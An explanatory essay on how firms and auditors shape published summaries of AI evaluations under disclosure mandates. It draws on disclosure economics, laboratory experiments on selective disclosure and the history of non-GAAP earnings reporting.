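# How Firms Choose What to Show When the Law Requires Only a Summary of AI Evaluations

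## What a summary mandate asks for and what it leaves to the firm

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A firm that sells scan-reading software might run it on a thousand old scans and count the tumours it misses. A chatbot's developer might ask it chemistry questions to see whether it could help someone make a weapon. An audit is an examination of a system or a firm against stated criteria, usually by an outside party. Several laws now require firms to evaluate or audit their AI systems and publish a summary of the results, but not the full record. Such a requirement is a summary-publication mandate, or summary mandate. New York City imposes one on employers that use automated hiring tools, and California imposes one on the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

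A summary leaves things out, so someone has to decide what goes in. Often the firm itself decides, or an auditor it pays.

### Evaluations and audits

Papers differ in how they distinguish evaluations from audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. It distinguishes this from verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used for training. An audit can draw on both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler distinction, in which the audit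 is the formal process and evaluations are specific pieces of work within it, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or a round of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

This layering gives a firm more than one thing to summarise, so it may publish the auditor's verdict but not the scores, or publish the scores and leave out the auditor's reservations.

The word "audit" may also suggest more independence than exists. By convention, a first-party audit is conducted by a company on its own products, a second-party audit by a contractual partner such as a customer, and a third-party audit by an ostensibly independent body. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and were sceptical of these labels. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access,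 and if little has to happen afterwards, a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit".

### From raw data to reader

A New York City employer that uses software to screen job applicants has records of who applied and whom the software passed, and it has a good deal of say over which of these records reach the auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the hiring-audit law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, says the law has no specific requirement about this historical data. An employer may limit the data to one region or period, though the audit should explain why.

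In an invented example, the tool passed 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women in one year, and 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women in the next. The usual measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For women it is 0.18/0.20 = 0.90 in the first year, 0.21/0.30 = 0.70 in the second, and 0.195/0.25 = 0.78 over both years together. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. An employer that hands over only the first year's records can therefore publish a ratio of 0.90, and every number in its summary will be correct. The summary must give the source of the data, so an attentive reader could learn that the audit covered a single year, but not what the ratio was in the other year.

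The auditor uses the data to produce a full report. Brundage and colleagues propose that a report for a frontier developer include the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them (including refusals of access), the level of assurance, the conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. They also propose that another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps. Practice can fall well short of this. Raji and colleagues describe a voluntary audit of HireVue, a company that sells AI interviewing software, by the consulting firm ORCAA. HireVue commissioned the audit and controlled its scope. ORCAA reviewed the documentation of only one candidate assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models.

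Someone then has to turn the report into a public document. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company could publish the summary together with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. HireVue instead publicized the results through its own public relations channels and required anyone who wanted to see them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In October 2026, frontier AI companies and outside evaluators were still negotiating who would control what was published. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence" days later. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could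 publish because they feared for their trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays more of the Reuters account. Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, the sources said, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

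Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts on evaluation, some of whom said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports without going into detail, because they lack time and technical understanding. Such readers are unlikely to reconstruct the choices that other people made before the summary reached them.

### The choices a summary leaves open

Between the test and the web page, a firm or its auditor may have a say in the following:

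- Whether the law covers the system. New York's law applies to a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, so an employer that regards its software as a minor aid publishes nothing.
- Which measure to report. Raji and colleagues cite critics who accused HireVue of promoting a narrow focus on fairness while diverting attention from harder questions, such as whether the product was valid at all.
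- Which data to use. Where an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may turn to test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements.
- Which comparison to draw. The comparison score is known as the baseline. A model that scores 60% on a test of weapons-related biology looks harmless beside human experts who score 80%, and worrying beside last year's model, which scored 30%.
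- Which cut-off to apply. In New York an auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so a group of 190 people can disappear from a pool of 10,000.
- Which wording to use. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by a method that it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that the claim did nothing to address the legal and ethical problems with how the company had sourced its face data.
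- Where to post the document. A New York employer may put it in the employment section of its own website or link to another site.

What firms may choose varies by law. New York prescribes the impact ratio but gives firms a fair amount of choice over which data to use. California requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, without naming any test that developers must run.

### Who else can see the full record

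How much the firm's choices matter depends partly on whether anyone else can check the summary against what lies behind it.

In some systems the regulator sees the full record and the public sees a summary. Medical devices in the United States are the clearest case. A manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing, in a filing called a 510(k), that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on these filings, *Content of a 510(k)*, calls for enough detail for the agency to decide on equivalence and says that some sections may run to 50 pages or more. Under the regulation, printed in eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, the public summary needs only enough detail for readers to understand the basis for the decision. A manufacturer can still put its best results forward in the summary, but agency officials can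 notice because they have the full filing.

The European Union has a looser version of this for general-purpose AI. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's code must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after its release and give it to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor, on request. The code recommends publication but doesn't require it, so the regulator can see more than the public does.

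Elsewhere the regulator itself receives only a summary. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act also exempts these summaries from the state's public records law.

Under New York's hiring law, it appears that nobody outside the firm and its auditor sees more than the public does. DCWP's guidance sets out duties to obtain an audit, post a summary and notify candidates, but it mentions no duty to file the full audit with the city. The city does not approve the auditors either. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP's web page on the law, invites the public to report employers that failed to post a summary. Such reports are a reasonable way to find missing summaries, but a member of the public who reads a misleading summary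 has nothing to compare it with.

### Strategic disclosure and how to recognise it

Strategic disclosure means choosing what to publish, and how, with readers' judgment in mind. The published information can still be true, as it is when the employer hands over only its better year, knowing what the other would show. Selective reporting is a broader term for publishing some results and leaving out others, for any reason. Most summaries involve selective reporting because they are summaries. Whether one is also strategic depends on the firm's reasons for leaving results out, which outsiders seldom know.

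Staufer and colleagues argue that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence reporting in misleading ways. This is surely right, but an incentive is not evidence that any company acted on it. The evidence comes in three grades, and treating a lower grade as a higher one causes much confusion.

The weakest grade is an observed omission, where something a reader would want to know is missing. For example, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, for how fully they disclosed the context of the tests. Only three reports gave details of how the organisation chose its auditors, of conflicts of interest or of contracts. Seven specified the auditors' access and resources. None stated the conditions under which the results would go out of date. These omissions are weak evidence that developers were hiding awkward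 facts, because evaluators with less reason to flatter the models left out some of the same information. The sample includes six reports by government AI institutes and by METR, an independent evaluator, and all six scored zero on auditor selection and conflicts of interest.

A stronger grade is an unfavourable pattern, where the omitted results tend to be the bad ones. To establish one, a researcher must get the missing results another way (from a regulator's file, an independent test, or a later disclosure) and show that they are worse than the published ones. This is hard to do. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely has enough detail for an outsider to tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

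The strongest grade of evidence is documented intent, such as an internal message, a contract or testimony that records why the firm left something out. Even then, the specific reason matters. The Reuters reporting is evidence that two companies wanted control over publication, but the motive it gives is protecting trade secrets, not hiding bad results.

A firm may publish a thin summary for several innocent reasons. One is cost. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that publicly traded US companies spend $2.2 million on average to comply with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and auditors of AI systems often work with little time or money. The firm may also be protecting trade secrets, which California's law explicitly allows developers to redact, along with material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Security can also justify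 withholding details of the tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that in fields like biosecurity the test questions and answer keys may be hazardous, and that a developer that trains on the questions spoils the test. Finally, a firm may omit information because no agreed standard calls for it. Of 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the audit process and only two for disclosures about auditors' access.

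Some of these explanations can be tested in principle. A firm that trims its summary to save money should drop good and bad results about equally, so if the omitted results are disproportionately bad, cost is a less likely reason. Secrecy and security are harder to test because information that a firm may properly withhold can also be bad news. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan an attack is both embarrassing to the developer and dangerous to publish. Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Disproportionately bad omissions therefore make strategic disclosure more likely but don't prove it.

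Firms faced these choices long before AI, in company accounts and investment fund prospectuses. Within AI, the public record is most complete for New York City's hiring audits, US public summaries of AI medical devices, the training-data summaries that the European Union requires, and the documents that developers publish with new models. Those documents include model cards, which briefly describe a model, its intended uses and its test results, and system cards, which are longer reports that frontier developers issue and that include safety tests.

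## Why firms do not simply disclose everything: the economics of disclosure

Around 1980 economists began to ask whether anyone needs to force firms to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the same argument in 1981. Readers assume that a silent firm has something to hide, so more and more firms should publish until nearly all have. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked reliably, firms would publish their full evaluations without any law, and a summary mandate would be redundant.

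### How silence unravels

Suppose many firms sell software whose quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. It may say nothing, but it can't lie. Buyers pay what they think the software is worth.

If no firm publishes its quality, buyers value every product at the average, 50. A firm with a quality of 80 is then undervalued by 30, so it publishes, and so does every other firm above 50. Buyers now know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50 and value them at 25, which gives firms between 25 and 50 a reason to publish. Buyers value the remaining silent firms at 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a firm with a quality of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers who can follow this reasoning will value a silent firm at zero from the start.

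The argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing, readers know that the firm has the evidence, and they assume the worst if they don't see it. The firm must also be able to show everything it has, but a summary by definition leaves some of it out.

### Costs, missing evidence and trusting readers

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some firms stay silent when disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors can use the information. If publishing costs a firm 10, unraveling stops at a quality of 20. Buyers value the silent firms, whose quality lies between 0 and 20, at the average of 10. A firm of quality 20 that publishes also ends up with 10 after paying the cost, so any firm below 20 does better to stay silent.

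A firm that weighs the cost of publishing a result against the impression it will make will publish the good results and omit the poor ones. Cost can therefore be a real reason for leaving results out even when the omitted results are disproportionately bad.

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, readers don't know whether the firm has any evidence to disclose. Suppose that half of the firms in the example have tested their software and the other half have nothing to publish because they haven't. Buyers can no longer assume the worst about a silent firm, because they can't tell whether it had poor results or never tested. A firm that has tested therefore stays silent if its quality is below about 41. Even if nine firms in ten have tested, those with quality below about 24 still stay silent.

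Readers of a frontier developer's safety report often can't tell why a result is missing. If the report gives no score for, say, hacking ability, the developer may never have run such a test, or it may have run one and disliked the result. A summary mandate reduces this uncertainty, since readers know the developer should at least have done the evaluation the law requires, but they still don't know what else it ran.

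Unraveling also fails if buyers are too trusting. If a quarter of buyers still value silent firms at 50 while the rest reason correctly, and the price reflects the average of their views, firms below 20 profit from staying silent.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested readers' scepticism in the laboratory. A sender learned a secret number and could either report it truthfully or withhold it, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate.

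Feedback made a large difference. When players learned the true number after every round, play moved toward full disclosure over time, much as the theory predicts. Readers of AI evaluations seldom get this feedback. A hospital that buys scan-reading software, for example, does not find out afterwards what the vendor's unpublished tests showed. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

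### The best of several tests

A mandate can make a firm disclose something, but a firm that has run many tests may be able to comply by publishing only the most flattering result. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly on average, but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The developer runs the test several times and publishes only the highest score.

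The size of the resulting exaggeration can be calculated from the distribution of the largest error. If a single run's error falls below x with probability F(x), the largest error in k independent runs falls below x with probability F(x)^k, because all k errors must fall below x. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the largest error averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10, and 1.87 for 20.

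| Runs | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Average published score (true score 60) | Spread of the best score, in points | Spread of the average of all runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 63.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 65.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The model actually achieved every score published in the table. Much the same arithmetic applies when a developer privately tests several variants of a model and publishes the top score, or when a fund manager compares returns with several benchmarks and publishes the most favorable comparison.

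A reader who knows that a developer published the best of 20 test runs can subtract 5.6 points from the score and be right on average. Without the number of runs, the reader can't tell a 60% model tested 20 times from a 65.6% model tested once. Suppose half of all developers run the test once and the other half publish the best of 20 runs. A reader who subtracts the average inflation of 2.8 points from every score will underrate the developers that ran the test once and overrate the others. The developers that ran it once then have a reason to run it more times and publish their best scores too.

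Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, studied how such doubts affect the firm. In their model, a sender announces one test and must publish its outcome, but can then run further tests in private and reveal only the outcomes it likes. In their example, adapted here to a hospital buying from a vendor, the hospital buys nothing if it thinks the chance that a product is good is below one third, two licences if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and three if it is higher. Suppose the announced test leaves the chance at one half, and the vendor then runs a decisive second test in private. If the product proves good, the vendor reveals the outcome and sells three licences. If it proves bad, the vendor says nothing and still hopes to sell two.

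A hospital that suspects this will discount the vendor's silence, and the vendor may end up worse off than if it could have promised to run no more tests. This happens only when the hospital is unsure how many extra tests the vendor could have run. If both know the limit is three, the vendor can prove it is hiding nothing by running three extra tests, even pointless ones, and publishing them all. The vendor can do almost as well when the hospital is nearly certain of the limit.

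Dai and colleagues took the disclosure problem from drug trials. They cite a finding that, of 4,209 trials whose results had to be reported, only 40.9% were reported within a year, as required. The missed deadlines don't prove concealment, since some sponsors may simply have been slow. But Dai and colleagues also cite legal filings which revealed that GSK had concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

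### When a chosen result helps the reader

Selection can help the reader. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a result that a sender picks as the best of several with one drawn at random, when the reader knows how many the sender had to pick from. If errors are normally distributed, the picked result is more informative. Extremely high scores are rare on a bell curve, so the best of 20 usually lands in a fairly narrow band. After the reader subtracts the expected exaggeration, the remaining error has a spread of 1.6 points, compared with 3 for a single run.

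For example, suppose a buyer wants to accept models with a true score of 63 and reject those with a true score of 60, but will tolerate accepting 5% of the weaker ones. If each developer publishes a single run, the buyer must set the cutoff at 64.9 and will reject 74% of the stronger models. If each publishes the best of 20 runs, the buyer can raise the cutoff to 68.4, still accept only 5% of the weaker models, and reject only 48% of the stronger ones.

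The effect of selection depends on the shape of the errors. With exponential errors, where most results cluster near the bottom and a few lie far above, the best of 20 results has about 26% more spread than a single result, so selection harms the reader. The Gumbel distribution is an intermediate case, in which picking the best of a known number of results shifts the whole distribution up by a fixed amount without changing its shape or spread. The reader can subtract that amount, so the sender gains nothing by searching for a flattering result.

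Di Tillio and colleagues apply this to the French *agrégation*, an examination for teaching posts. Candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. Whether this choice improves the examination depends on how a candidate's performance varies across subjects.

This comparison is only between one chosen result and one random result, so it is not a general defence of cherry-picking. A reader who could average all 20 runs would do better than with either. Even where picking the best result helps the reader, other kinds of selection can do harm. If errors are normally distributed, for example, the reader loses information when the sender shows only results above a fixed bar, as a firm might by publishing only passing scores.

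The reader must also know how many results the sender had. In the 2018 draft of the same paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the reader, although a chosen result can still be better than a random one. The effect of selection on a reader who doesn't suspect it depends on how cautious that reader is. A buyer who mistakes the best of 20 runs for a single run, and so leaves the bar at 64.9, accepts 64% of the weaker models instead of 5%. A much more cautious buyer, with a bar of 69, may gain. That buyer accepts 37% of the stronger models instead of 2%, while the share of weaker models accepted rises from 0.1% to just under 3%. If stronger and weaker models are equally common, even a buyer who considers a wrong acceptance twelve times as bad as a wrong rejection is better off.

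The 2021 paper also contains an argument for asking for less than the full record. If the firm may show all its results, unraveling pushes it to do so, and the reader has to spend time and effort working through them. When tests are very cheap to run and errors are normally distributed, the reader can do better by committing to look at only one result. The firm then runs many tests to get a good result, and the reader, who expects this, learns nearly as much from that single figure. This is a respectable case for short summaries, but it relies on readers correctly judging how much testing the firm did.

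### How much discretion to allow

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, asked how much choice to give a party that can disclose only some of what it knows. They showed that, under certain circumstances, rules that limit this choice make disclosures more informative and improve the decisions people base on them.

An invented example with pass-or-fail tests shows how this can happen. Half of all systems are good. A good system passes each of a set of hard tests half the time, and a bad system passes each one 10% of the time. The firm may publish one result, and the buyer trusts only systems that show a pass.

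- If the law names the test in advance, the buyer is right 70% of the time.
- If the firm may choose from three tests, the buyer is right 80% of the time, because a good system has an 87.5% chance of at least one pass and a bad system only 27%.
- If the firm may choose from ten, the buyer is right 67% of the time.
- If the firm may choose from 50, nearly every bad system has a pass to show, and the buyer might as well toss a coin.

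A little discretion therefore helps this buyer, but a lot of it makes the disclosure worthless, because once every firm can show a pass, a pass no longer separates good systems from bad. With normally distributed errors, a higher score is always possible, so extra runs keep helping a reader who knows how many there were. Plenty of what firms publish about AI resembles a pass, such as an impact ratio above 0.8 or a finding that a risk lies below some threshold.

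Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested how people behave as senders get more signals to choose from. In their laboratory game, the sender knew the truth and also saw some noisy signals about it. Senders could show the receiver at most one signal in some versions and at most three in others. They had either exactly that many signals to choose from, or 10, or 50. They couldn't fake a signal, and they gained when the receiver took a higher action, whatever the truth. The receiver gained by matching the action to the truth.

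When senders had no more signals than they could show, they often concealed the bad ones. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they usually showed as many as they were allowed and chose favourable ones. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but remained too optimistic. Their mistakes about concealed and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection did more harm overall because it was far more common.

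A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, showed their best signals when the truth was good but not when it was bad. Because of them, receivers could learn more from the messages than the theory predicted.

These results complicate the case for a summary mandate. Requiring senders to show their full allowance accomplishes little when their pool is much larger than the allowance, because few would have shown less anyway. Even where senders could show everything, a mandate had mixed results in the researchers' simulations, because the silence of deception-averse senders had itself been informative. Farina and colleagues doubt that a direct ban on selection could be enforced, because selection is hard to detect, and they warn that indirect remedies can backfire.

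The researchers told receivers how large the pool was, so that wrong guesses about its size would not blur the findings. Someone reading a summary of an AI evaluation usually isn't told the pool's size, and probably finds it harder to judge how sceptical to be.

### Truthful but hard to read

Even a law that forced firms to report every result truthfully would leave them some choice over how to present it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied that choice in an experiment in *Complex Disclosure*. The experiment resembles mandated disclosure more closely than their work on silence does, because senders had to report the truth.

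The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and decided how many numbers, from 1 to 20, the report would contain. A computer then generated that many whole numbers between -10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could report "3" or make the receiver add up 20 numbers that totaled 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess. As in the game about silence, senders wanted high guesses and receivers wanted accurate ones. In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds each, switched between the two roles, and learned the truth after every round.

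In theory, senders should abandon needless complexity for the same reason they abandon silence. A sender with the highest score, a 10, will report it plainly. Receivers should then assume that a complicated report hides at most a 9, which gives a sender with a 9 a reason to report plainly too, and so on down the scale. Only senders with the lowest score, a 1, would have no reason to be plain.

This did not happen. The average report contained 9.7 numbers. More than 72% of senders whose secret number was 1 or 2 used at least 15 numbers, while more than 72% of those with a 9 or a 10 used five or fewer. Complexity also benefited senders. Receivers guessed 1.18 too high on average when the secret number was 1 and 0.94 too high when it was 2, but only about 0.4 too low when it was 9 or 10.

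Receivers suspected that complex reports hid low numbers. Asked afterwards what number usually lay behind a report of 16 to 20 figures, they said 2.5 on average. The true average was 3.6, so they were if anything too suspicious. Yet when they had such a report in front of them, their guesses averaged 4.2. Jin and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, with receivers trusting their own hurried addition too much and giving too little weight to what the complexity implied.

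An arithmetic test at the end gives this some support. Of the 160 participants who tried to add up four tables of 20 numbers, 34% got all four right, but 42% thought they had. The gap is modest, and the journal version of *Complex Disclosure* is more guarded. It allows that the mistakes could come from either overconfidence or naivety about why senders use complexity.

Repeated feedback had led to nearly full disclosure in the game where senders could stay silent. In this game it helped only somewhat. Receivers lowered their guesses about complex reports over the rounds, but senders with low numbers kept using long reports and, on average, kept benefiting from them. So even readers who have learned from experience that firms use complexity to hide bad news may still be misled by it.

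Making players add up 20 numbers in the laboratory game served only to obscure, whereas a real safety report may be long because there is a lot to explain. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) describes evidence that company managers use complex disclosures to obfuscate in some cases and to inform in others. It also finds that complexity does not simply rise as a firm's performance worsens. Readers therefore can't take a long report as a sign of bad news in the way that players could take a long list of numbers.

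The University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026) describes research, co-authored by the finance professor Jared Williams, on how even experienced investors may rationally choose to ignore complicated disclosures.

Mandates may nonetheless be most useful when information is hard to read. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) modelled a market in which only some customers can understand what a firm discloses. If too few of them can, the firm may choose not to disclose, in which case unraveling never starts. A mandate then benefits at least some customers and may also benefit firms. AI evaluations fit this description fairly well, since few of the people they affect could interpret the raw results.

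## Company accounts and fund prospectuses: choosing the earnings figure and the benchmark

A US company listed on a stock exchange must publish its profit or loss under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US accounting rules. Many companies also publish a second, non-GAAP profit figure, usually called adjusted earnings, that leaves out certain costs or gains. The company decides what to leave out, so it has much the same freedom as a firm that summarises an AI evaluation, except that the company must also publish the GAAP figure.

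### How two exclusions turn a loss into a profit

Suppose a software company has $100 million in revenue in a year. It spends $92 million on ordinary running costs, gives its staff shares worth $9 million, and spends $5 million closing an office. Its official result is a loss of $6 million. In its press release, it adds back the last two costs and reports an adjusted profit of $8 million.

| Item | $ million |
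|---|---|
| Official result | -6 |
| Add back shares given to staff | +9 |
| Add back cost of closing the office | +5 |
| Adjusted result | 8 |

The company can defend both exclusions. Giving staff shares uses no cash, and the company may never close another office, so the $8 million figure could be a better guide to next year than the official loss. But staff who stopped receiving shares would probably want higher salaries, and if the company closes an office every other year, closures are a regular cost of its business.

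IMA, an association of management accountants, describes how the online discount company Groupon featured a measure called adjusted CSOI in its filing to sell shares to the public. The measure turned an official loss into a profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made Groupon file again. The new version kept the measure, with a note that it was not a valuation metric but gave the company "critical visibility into our business". IMA cites studies in which only 13.5% of announcements with adjusted earnings turned a loss into a profit.

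### Evidence that adjusted figures inform and that they flatter

Companies usually say that they exclude costs that won't recur or that don't use cash. Researchers test this by checking whether the excluded costs help to predict later results. They fit an equation of this form to thousands of quarterly reports:

later performance = a + b × adjusted earnings + c × excluded items + other factors

Later performance is the total over the next four quarters. c should be about zero if the excluded costs were one-off, and about 4 if they came back in full every quarter.

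Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade Later*, ran this test on the figures that US managers published between 2003 and 2023. In 2013–2023, $1 of adjusted earnings was associated with $2.84 of operating earnings over the following year, while $1 of excluded costs was associated with a reduction of 64 cents. For operating cash flow, the corresponding amounts were $2.56 and a reduction of 27 cents. Adjusted earnings were a far better guide to future results than the excluded costs, which supports the companies' case for publishing them. But some of the excluded costs did recur, and they predicted later results more than twice as strongly as in 2003–2012.

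One reason may be that companies now exclude more of their ordinary costs. By 2023, 89% of managers' adjusted figures left out recurring items, up from 68% in 2003. The median size of these exclusions rose from 6 cents per share in 2013 to 13 cents in 2023. Ashby and colleagues also read 550 announcements to see what companies had removed. In the later period, 38.5% excluded the gradual write-off of intangible assets such as patents, 34.6% excluded restructuring costs, and 34.3% excluded share-based pay. More than a third excluded an item too unusual to fit any common category.

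Like most researchers in this field, Ashby and colleagues consider an exclusion poor if it predicts later results. This test is a little unfair to companies that exclude pay in shares, since they typically argue that such pay uses no cash, not that it will stop. The link with later cash flow is a bigger problem for that argument, though it is weaker than the link with later results.

Adjusted figures also tend to be higher than official ones. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, studied nearly 31,000 quarterly results from 1998 to 2004 in which the two figures differed. Official earnings averaged 6.4 cents per share and adjusted earnings 19.8 cents. Unusual items such as write-downs and closures are more often costs than gains, so this gap doesn't prove that companies were trying to look more profitable. But Kolev and colleagues cite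 studies in which managers appeared to use adjusted earnings to reach profit targets, and in which companies gave more emphasis to whichever figure looked better.

The evidence on forecasts is similarly mixed. The Center On Executive Compensation summarises 2025 research from the University of Georgia on companies that forecast adjusted revenue, for example by removing the effect of exchange rates. The share of large and mid-sized US companies issuing such forecasts rose from 1.5% in 2005 to 22.7% in 2021. The forecasts gave investors important information, but they were also associated with overly optimistic expectations.

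Stock analysts provide some check on managers because they decide for themselves which costs to exclude. Earlier research found that managers' exclusions were least reliable when no analyst published an adjusted figure for the same company. Such cases fell from 13.6% of cases with an adjusted figure in 2003–2012 to about 5.4% in 2013–2023. However, the costs that analysts exclude now also predict later results, which they mostly didn't before. Ashby and colleagues therefore question whether analysts still restrain managers as well as they once did.

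### Regulation G and what changed after it

After the accounting scandals of 2001, the SEC warned that adjusted figures could mislead investors, and Congress told it to write rules. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) introduced Regulation G, which took effect that March. A company that publishes an adjusted figure must also give the closest official figure and a reconciliation, which lists the differences between the two, as the table above does. The SEC expected this to take a junior accountant about half an hour.

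Related rules go further for SEC filings and earnings releases, where the official figure must have "equal or greater prominence". In filings, a company also can't describe a cost as non-recurring if a similar one occurred in the past two years or is reasonably likely to occur in the next two. The company may still exclude the cost under another description if the result isn't misleading.

The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff interpretations last updated in December 2022, gives examples of what can break the rules:

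- putting the adjusted figure before the official one in a headline, or in bolder type
- calling adjusted profit a "record performance" without an equally prominent description of the official result
- removing unusual losses but keeping unusual gains
- removing a type of cost this year but not last year, without explaining the change

The staff also believe that an adjusted figure can be so misleading that even a detailed account of every adjustment would not fix it. Companies have considerable latitude with these figures because, as *Non-GAAP earnings disclosure post 2010 SEC regulation change* notes, they are not subject to audit.

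Kolev and colleagues tested whether the SEC's intervention improved companies' exclusions by comparing the 13 quarters before mid-2001 with the 13 quarters after, using about 105,000 quarterly results. Each $1 of exclusions was associated with 55 cents of expenses over the next year before the intervention and 24 cents afterwards. They also found 28 companies that had often published adjusted earnings and then stopped. These companies' exclusions had been less reliable than other companies' before the intervention, which suggests that the extra scrutiny led some of the companies with the least reliable exclusions to stop publishing adjusted earnings.

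However, some companies seem to have adapted. Kolev and colleagues divided the exclusions into special items, which companies present as unusual, and everything else. After the intervention, special items predicted later costs better than before, while the other exclusions predicted them less well. Kolev and colleagues infer that managers had moved ordinary costs into the special category, for instance by counting normal severance pay as part of a restructuring. A reconciliation shows investors that the company excluded a restructuring charge, but not whether all the costs in it belonged there. Auditors may let such reclassification pass because moving a cost between lines doesn't change the official profit.

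The improvement from 55 cents to 24 is large, but it can't be credited to the reconciliation alone. The "after" period begins nearly two years before Regulation G took effect, and it includes the scandals, the SEC's warning and a new law. The study also had no comparison group of similar companies unaffected by these events. Kolev and colleagues checked whether a change in the accounting rules for goodwill could explain the result, and it apparently could not. Their test may also miss some abuse because their measure of later profit leaves out special items, so a company that booked a "special" restructuring charge every year would look better than it should.

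Other researchers found smaller effects. Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, report modest declines in how often companies excluded costs and how often their adjusted earnings met or beat forecasts. *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* offers some evidence that managers became less likely to exclude recurring items that analysts had left in.

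The effects of a later SEC intervention partly wore off. In 2016 SEC staff tightened their guidance and began writing to companies whose adjusted figures they considered misleading. Ashby and colleagues find that the share of managers publishing adjusted earnings then fell and settled at around 43%, below its 2015 level. The excluded costs also became less predictive of later results, but their predictive power has since returned almost to its 2016 level.

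In *Policy implications of research on non-GAAP reporting*, the accounting researchers Black and Christensen argue that the SEC staff's guidance may have gone too far in restricting some adjusted figures, and they favour relaxing it slightly. They also support proposals to break the official income statement into more detailed lines, which would make it easier for investors to make their own adjustments.

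### Choosing last year's figure

A company can also make its profit look better by choosing what to compare it with. Suppose it earned $8 million this quarter and $10 million in the same quarter last year, including a one-off gain of $3 million from selling a building. If the company mentions the gain, investors can subtract it and compare $8 million with $7 million, so profit appears to have grown. If last year's $10 million instead included a $3 million loss on the building, mentioning the loss would raise the comparison figure to $13 million and make the drop in profit look larger, so the company has a reason to leave it out.

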